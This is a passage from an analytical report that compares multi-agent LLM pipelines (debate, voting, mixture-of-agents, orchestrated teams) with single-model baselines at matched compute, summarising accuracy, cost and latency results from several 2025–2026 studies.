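Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then reread the results tables of nine published studies, which covered 516 pipeline configurations. Five of the studies reported both a quick answer and a sampled baseline, which gave 318 pairs of comparisons. The pipeline beat the quick answer in 123 of them, but in 53 of those it did not beat the sampled baseline.

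Only about 15 of the 53 wins were larger than the margin of error, so changing the baseline may have had a smaller effect than it seems. The pipelines beat a single quick answer in only 39% of the pairs, which is perhaps more surprising.

Across all 474 comparisons with a sampled or resource-matched baseline, the pipelines scored 4.2 points lower on average and did not beat the baseline in 74% of cases. The average was negative in all eight studies that made such comparisons. The ninth study, which compared accuracy across a range of budgets, had a positive average of 2.0 points but contributed only two configurations.

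The average deficit of 4.2 points may not hold for pipelines in general. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five without a search protocol. One paper contributed 180 of the 516 configurations, and without it the average deficit falls to 2.9 points. Results also depend on who does the testing. A design method by Ke and colleagues scored 8.9 points above the baselines in their own tables, but 2.4 points below the baseline in a later audit by others.

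The selection also left out some of the best results for pipelines. The audit took only 18 comparisons from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), all on software and command-line tasks, because the paper reported the accuracies the audit needed for each model only on those tasks. The average therefore excludes the paper's large gains on financial research.

An average over hundreds of designs also doesn't show whether the one design a developer would pick, preferably a good one, beats a vote. The audit mainly shows that few published comparisons support the claim that a design does, since 51 of the 516 configurations beat a rival that had used at least as much of the matched resources.

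### Debate and voting at the same number of tokens

*PACE* includes a small experiment of the kind it recommends. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi drew 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B for each of 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, and measured how the accuracy of a vote among the answers rose with the number of tokens used. Other pipelines could then be compared with a vote that used the same number of tokens.

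A debate among five copies over three rounds scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote among 16 answers scored 58.1% and used 13,982. The vote's lead was 1.5 points when calculated from unrounded scores, with a 95% interval from 6.5 points in the vote's favour to 3.5 points in the debate's. This makes a debate advantage of more than 3.5 points unlikely for this model, but it doesn't establish that voting is better. The debate used about as many tokens as 22 answers. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi later extended the pool to 24 answers to account for this, the vote's lead grew to 2.6 points.

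Mixture-of-agents, which merges several drafts, scored 7.2 points lower than the vote at the same number of tokens (interval 2.8 to 11.8).

Taking a vote on the debaters' first answers, without the debate, would have used 78% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by an estimated 0.8 points, well within the margin of error. After debating, all five instances agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when five instances answered independently.

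The experiment can't compare debate with longer thinking, because the model has no thinking mode and wrote slightly fewer tokens than usual when Sajjadi Mohammadabadi prompted it to think more.

### One long chain of thought against five pipelines

Tran and Kiela made that comparison with models that do reason before answering: Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 70-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions came from two benchmarks, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and required the model to link several facts. For instance, a model might have to identify a film's director, then the university the director attended, then when that university was founded.

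The single call received the whole thinking budget, and each pipeline divided the same budget among its instances. In the sequential pipeline, workers took the steps of a plan in order. In the subtask pipeline, they worked on separate parts at the same time. The role pipeline gave the full question to two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic. In the debate, two instances answered and then criticised each other. In the ensemble, several instances answered independently and a judge picked one answer. These are the average accuracies over the four models and two benchmarks:

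| Thinking tokens allowed | Single call | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
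| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With a thinking budget of 100 tokens, four of the five pipelines beat the single call, and debate beat it by eight points. Tran and Kiela give these results little weight because 100 tokens is too few for any useful reasoning, but that doesn't explain why the pipelines did better. They may have done better because each pipeline makes several calls and each call writes a reply, so the model can reason in its replies even when it has almost no thinking budget.

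The single call has its clearest advantage at 1,000 tokens, where it leads the best pipeline by three points. Splitting the budget four ways leaves each worker with few tokens, so the pipelines need a larger total for their workers to reason properly. By 10,000 tokens, the role pipeline, the debate and the ensemble have nearly caught up. Only the pipelines that break the question into steps or subtasks still trail by more than a point. The paper's title, which says that single agents outperform multi-agent systems, fits the results in the middle of this table better than those at the bottom.

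The results also vary by model. On MuSiQue with 5,000 tokens, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 41.9% to 47.0%. But a single call scored 45.5% when prompted to list the question's ambiguities and possible readings before answering, so a better prompt gave most of the gain. With the DeepSeek model on the same benchmark, the single call scored 41.9%, higher than the best pipeline's 35.7%.

Arrangements with the same token limit didn't always use the same number of tokens. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed about 260 tokens of thinking per question in a single call and about 530 in the sequential pipeline. The single call was still right more often, 33% of the time compared with 29%. Qwen used nearly the same amount in both arrangements, and its single call was also more accurate.

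The two methods often succeeded on different questions. Of 1,175 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 correctly only as a single call and 72 only as a pipeline. On the 72 that only the pipeline got right, it considered about twice as many people, places and things as the single call. On the 124 that only the single call got right, the pipeline tended to drift off the question, and in 23 of them it reached the right answer in its reasoning but didn't return it. Some of this disagreement would appear between any two attempts at hard questions, so it isn't evidence that the pipeline has abilities the single call lacks.

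For text questions without tools, Tran and Kiela's results support giving one instance a moderate budget before splitting it among several. They don't show whether one long chain of thought beats a vote among several shorter ones, because none of the five pipelines is a plain majority vote, and even the ensemble relies on a judge.

### Tasks with tools and many steps

Question-answering benchmarks may be unfair to pipelines because they offer little work to divide among instances. Kim, Gu and their co-authors at Google and MIT tested nine models on six kinds of work that require tools and repeated interaction. They compared a single agent with four pipelines: independent workers whose outputs were joined by software, workers under a lead instance, workers that discuss among themselves, and a hybrid of the last two. The single agent could take as many steps as a whole team combined. The changes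 below are relative to the single agent's average score.

| Task | Best pipeline | Worst pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Financial research | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information in web documents | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average score on financial research rose from 34.9% with a single agent to 63.1% with a lead instance and workers. The single agent looked up news and company filings one after another and tended to cover too few of them, whereas each worker could take one kind of source.

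Crafting an item in Minecraft takes only a few steps, and each depends on the one before. A single agent making a diorite wall looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A pipeline might have one instance look up the recipe, a second check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third do the crafting. Only the third would do work that needed a separate turn, and messages between the three would use up some of the limited steps.

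The comparison gives each system the same number of steps, but not the same number of tokens. By Kim and colleagues' measure, coordination overhead was 285% of the single agent's baseline with a lead instance and 515% in the hybrid, so the finance gain wasn't achieved with equal compute. The pipeline of independent workers didn't use voting to combine answers, so none of the five systems is a proper sampled baseline. On the software and command-line tasks, each configuration was tested on only 20 problems, so one more success changes its score by five percentage points.

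The study is best known for finding that adding agents tends to lower the score when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Crafting (56.8% for the single agent) and finance fit this rule. Office tasks are a mild exception, with a small gain even though the single agent scored 62.9%. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), reports that in 94% of configurations on the software and command-line tasks, the 45% threshold correctly predicted whether coordination would help. It calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

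Even that may be too favorable, because pipelines rarely helped on those two benchmarks, and a rule that always predicted no benefit would probably have scored well too. The threshold is also hard to separate from the kind of task, since the tasks that single agents already did well were often hard to divide.

### Six pipelines built on GPT-4.1

In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt six well-known pipelines on common software, BenchAgent, so that all used the same model, tools and scoring. They ran each one three times on 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks. A single agent averaged 76.7%. Five of the pipelines scored 1.7 to 8.8 points lower, and the sixth, EvoAgent, scored 79.7% with 1.27 times as many tokens as the single agent.

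EvoAgent's lead comes mostly from one benchmark of difficult reasoning puzzles, where it raised accuracy from 78.3% to 94.6%. This benchmark accounts for about 65 of the roughly 100 extra questions it got right in each run. EvoAgent tries variations of its agents' prompts, so some of its gain may come from better prompts, which a single instance could also use.

The effects differed widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. ChatEval, a pipeline in which instances with different roles discuss an answer, raised the score on following detailed instructions from 63.1% to 85.3% but lowered the score on competition maths from 48.9% to 4.4%. Overall, it used 4.3 times as many tokens as the single agent, and its average score was slightly lower. A debate raised accuracy on short programming problems from 85.0% to 94.7% but lowered it on the same competition maths to 27.8%.

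ChatEval seems to have lost many right answers it had already found. In one run on grade-school maths, Fu and colleagues could compare the first expert's answer with the final output on 371 problems. The discussion changed 36 right answers to wrong ones and 6 wrong answers to right ones. In at least one case, the roles' replies still contained the right answer, but the final step dropped it.

Fu and colleagues also used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve searching, reading files and using tools. A pipeline called Jarvis, which plans a task and hands the parts to separate executors, scored 46.7% compared with 37.6% for the single agent, and it used 28% fewer tokens. However, this result came from a single run, and the ranking of scores reversed when the researchers switched to Qwen3-32B, with which the single agent scored 30.9% and Jarvis 26.1%.

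The software around a model may matter more than the number of instances. Claude Code, running GPT-4.1 and creating subagents as needed, scored 66.7% on GAIA using about a ninth as many tokens as the single agent. Because it ran under different limits, Fu and colleagues don't attribute the improvement to the subagents. The gap does suggest that their single agent was a fairly weak baseline, at least on these tasks.

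### Automated designs and one made by experts

Some systems design the pipeline themselves, by searching over possible arrangements or by training a model to choose among them. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, compared six such systems with a vote among five answers. These are the results for GPT-5, with the total cost of each test in brackets:

| Task | One call | Vote among five | Best automated design |
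|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 87.1% ($7) | 87.4% ($46) | 87.0% ($39) |
| Expert-level maths | 29.9% ($34) | 33.9% ($116) | 38.2% ($1,288) |
| Software bugs | 43.9% ($15) | 57.1% ($286) | 56.0% ($227) |
| Web research on fixed documents | 83.3% ($13) | 83.9% ($67) | 81.6% ($126) |
| Puzzles about share trades | 48.5% ($147) | 57.0% ($478) | 63.0% ($910) |

Picking the best of six designs after seeing the results makes the pipelines look better than they are, yet the vote still matched or beat them on three of the five tasks. On the science questions and the web research, even the vote barely improved on a single call, and it cost about five or six times as much.

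Jwalapuram and colleagues conclude that automated pipelines consistently do worse than voting, but the maths results don't fit that conclusion. Besides the expensive design in the table, MAS-Orchestra scored 37.6% for $147, which is 3.7 points more than the vote for 27% more money. A vote with two extra answers would have cost about the same and probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since going from one answer to five had added only four points. MAS-Orchestra uses a separately trained model to choose the arrangement, so it does more than run extra copies of GPT-5.

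Some of the cost figures include the one-time expense of searching for a design, which a developer could spread over many later questions. The baselines, a single call and a vote, also had a small advantage, because the researchers reported each one's best score from several test runs on each task. The vote on software bugs cost 19 times as much as one call even though it used only five answers, so the two cost figures probably come from different set-ups.

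The researchers often found little cooperation between instances in the automated designs. In one system, GPT-5 instances all agreed immediately in over 90% of cases. Another system searched for the best arrangement of instances, but half of its 14 final designs just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, which is nearly the same as the vote it was compared with. Giving instances expert roles such as "Molecular Chemist" worked slightly worse than calling them all assistants (53.4% versus 54.4%).

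The share-trading puzzles were meant to suit pipelines. Each puzzle lists a month of prices for several companies and the trades of two to six investors. The task is to find which investor could have reached a given profit first. The work for each investor is separate until the final comparison.

For this task, Jwalapuram and colleagues also designed a pipeline by hand. One instance turns the puzzle into a structured list of investors and targets. For each investor, another instance extracts the relevant prices and trades, and a third does the arithmetic using only that extract. An ordinary Python program runs these chains in parallel and compares the results. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 57.0% with the vote to 96.5% with the pipeline, while the cost increased only from $478 to $555.

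This is the largest gain at similar cost in any of these studies, but it isn't clear how much of it came from using several instances. People who had written the puzzles also wrote the steps for solving them, and the program did the final comparison. For that reason, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists the result as a case of unmatched tools. A fairer comparison would be with one instance that had the same steps in its prompt and could run code. The puzzles average about 4,300 tokens, so everything would have fit easily in that instance's context.

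The expert design didn't help every model much. GPT-4o improved only from 22.1% to 22.6%, apparently because it kept making mistakes when looking up numbers and calculating with them.

### Results and costs by type of task

*KI-Agentenschwärme* (2026), an article by the German IT consultancy ctsd, reports that Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, found better results from several agents in only one of four tests, while costs rose by a factor of up to 5.1. This finding is consistent with the studies above but deserves less weight because the account is second-hand.

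For each type of task, the table below lists the strongest method that a pipeline was compared with and the pipeline's cost relative to that method.

| Type of task | Strongest rival tested | Result for the pipeline | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi) | Vote at equal tokens | Debate 1.5 points lower, mixture-of-agents 7.2 lower | Equal tokens |
| Linking several facts (Tran and Kiela) | One call with the same thinking limit | Best pipeline 3.0 points lower at 1,000 tokens, about level at 10,000 | Equal thinking limit |
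| Expert-level maths (Jwalapuram and colleagues) | Vote among five | MAS-Orchestra 3.7 points higher | 1.3 times |
| Searching, files and tools (Fu and colleagues) | One agent | Jarvis 9.1 points higher with GPT-4.1, 4.8 lower with Qwen3-32B | 0.7 to 0.8 times |
| Financial research (Kim and colleagues) | One agent with the same step limit | 28.2 points higher with a lead instance | Equal steps, more coordination |
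| Steps that depend on each other (Kim and colleagues) | One agent with the same step limit | 22.2 points lower at best | Equal steps, more coordination |
| Separable puzzles, steps supplied by experts (Jwalapuram and colleagues) | Vote among five, without code | 39.5 points higher | 1.2 times |

The baselines get weaker towards the bottom of the table, so the large gains there are less certain than the small differences at the top. None of these studies tested a single agent on the financial research task with the same number of tokens as the team, or with a vote over several of its answers. Such a test would show whether the team's advantage comes from dividing up the sources or from reading more of them.

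### When speed justifies the cost

All of these comparisons measure computation and mostly leave out waiting time. A developer may reasonably pay more to get a result sooner. The team of ten Claude instances, for example, finished searches 5.9 times faster than a single instance.

How much time parallel instances save depends on how much of the work can happen at once. Suppose 80% of a task divides evenly among ten instances and the other 20% has to run in order. The ten instances then need 0.2 + 0.8/10, or 28%, of the time that one instance would take, so they finish about 3.6 times faster. Even unlimited instances could never be more than five times faster, because the 20% would still have to run in order. If the instances also have to read each other's findings, the saving is smaller.

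A debate usually saves no time, because each round has to wait for the slowest instance in the previous one. In *ST-Bench*, the pipelines that beat a single answer took 1.85 to 4.5 times as long. A vote is better suited to running in parallel because no answer depends on another, so five answers take only as long as the slowest of them.

Paying for multiple instances to get a faster result makes most sense when someone is waiting for it and the parts of the job are nearly independent, such as searching separate collections of documents or testing many candidate fixes for a bug. The comparison should then be with the fastest single instance, not the cheapest. A single instance that can send four searches in one turn may already be fast enough.
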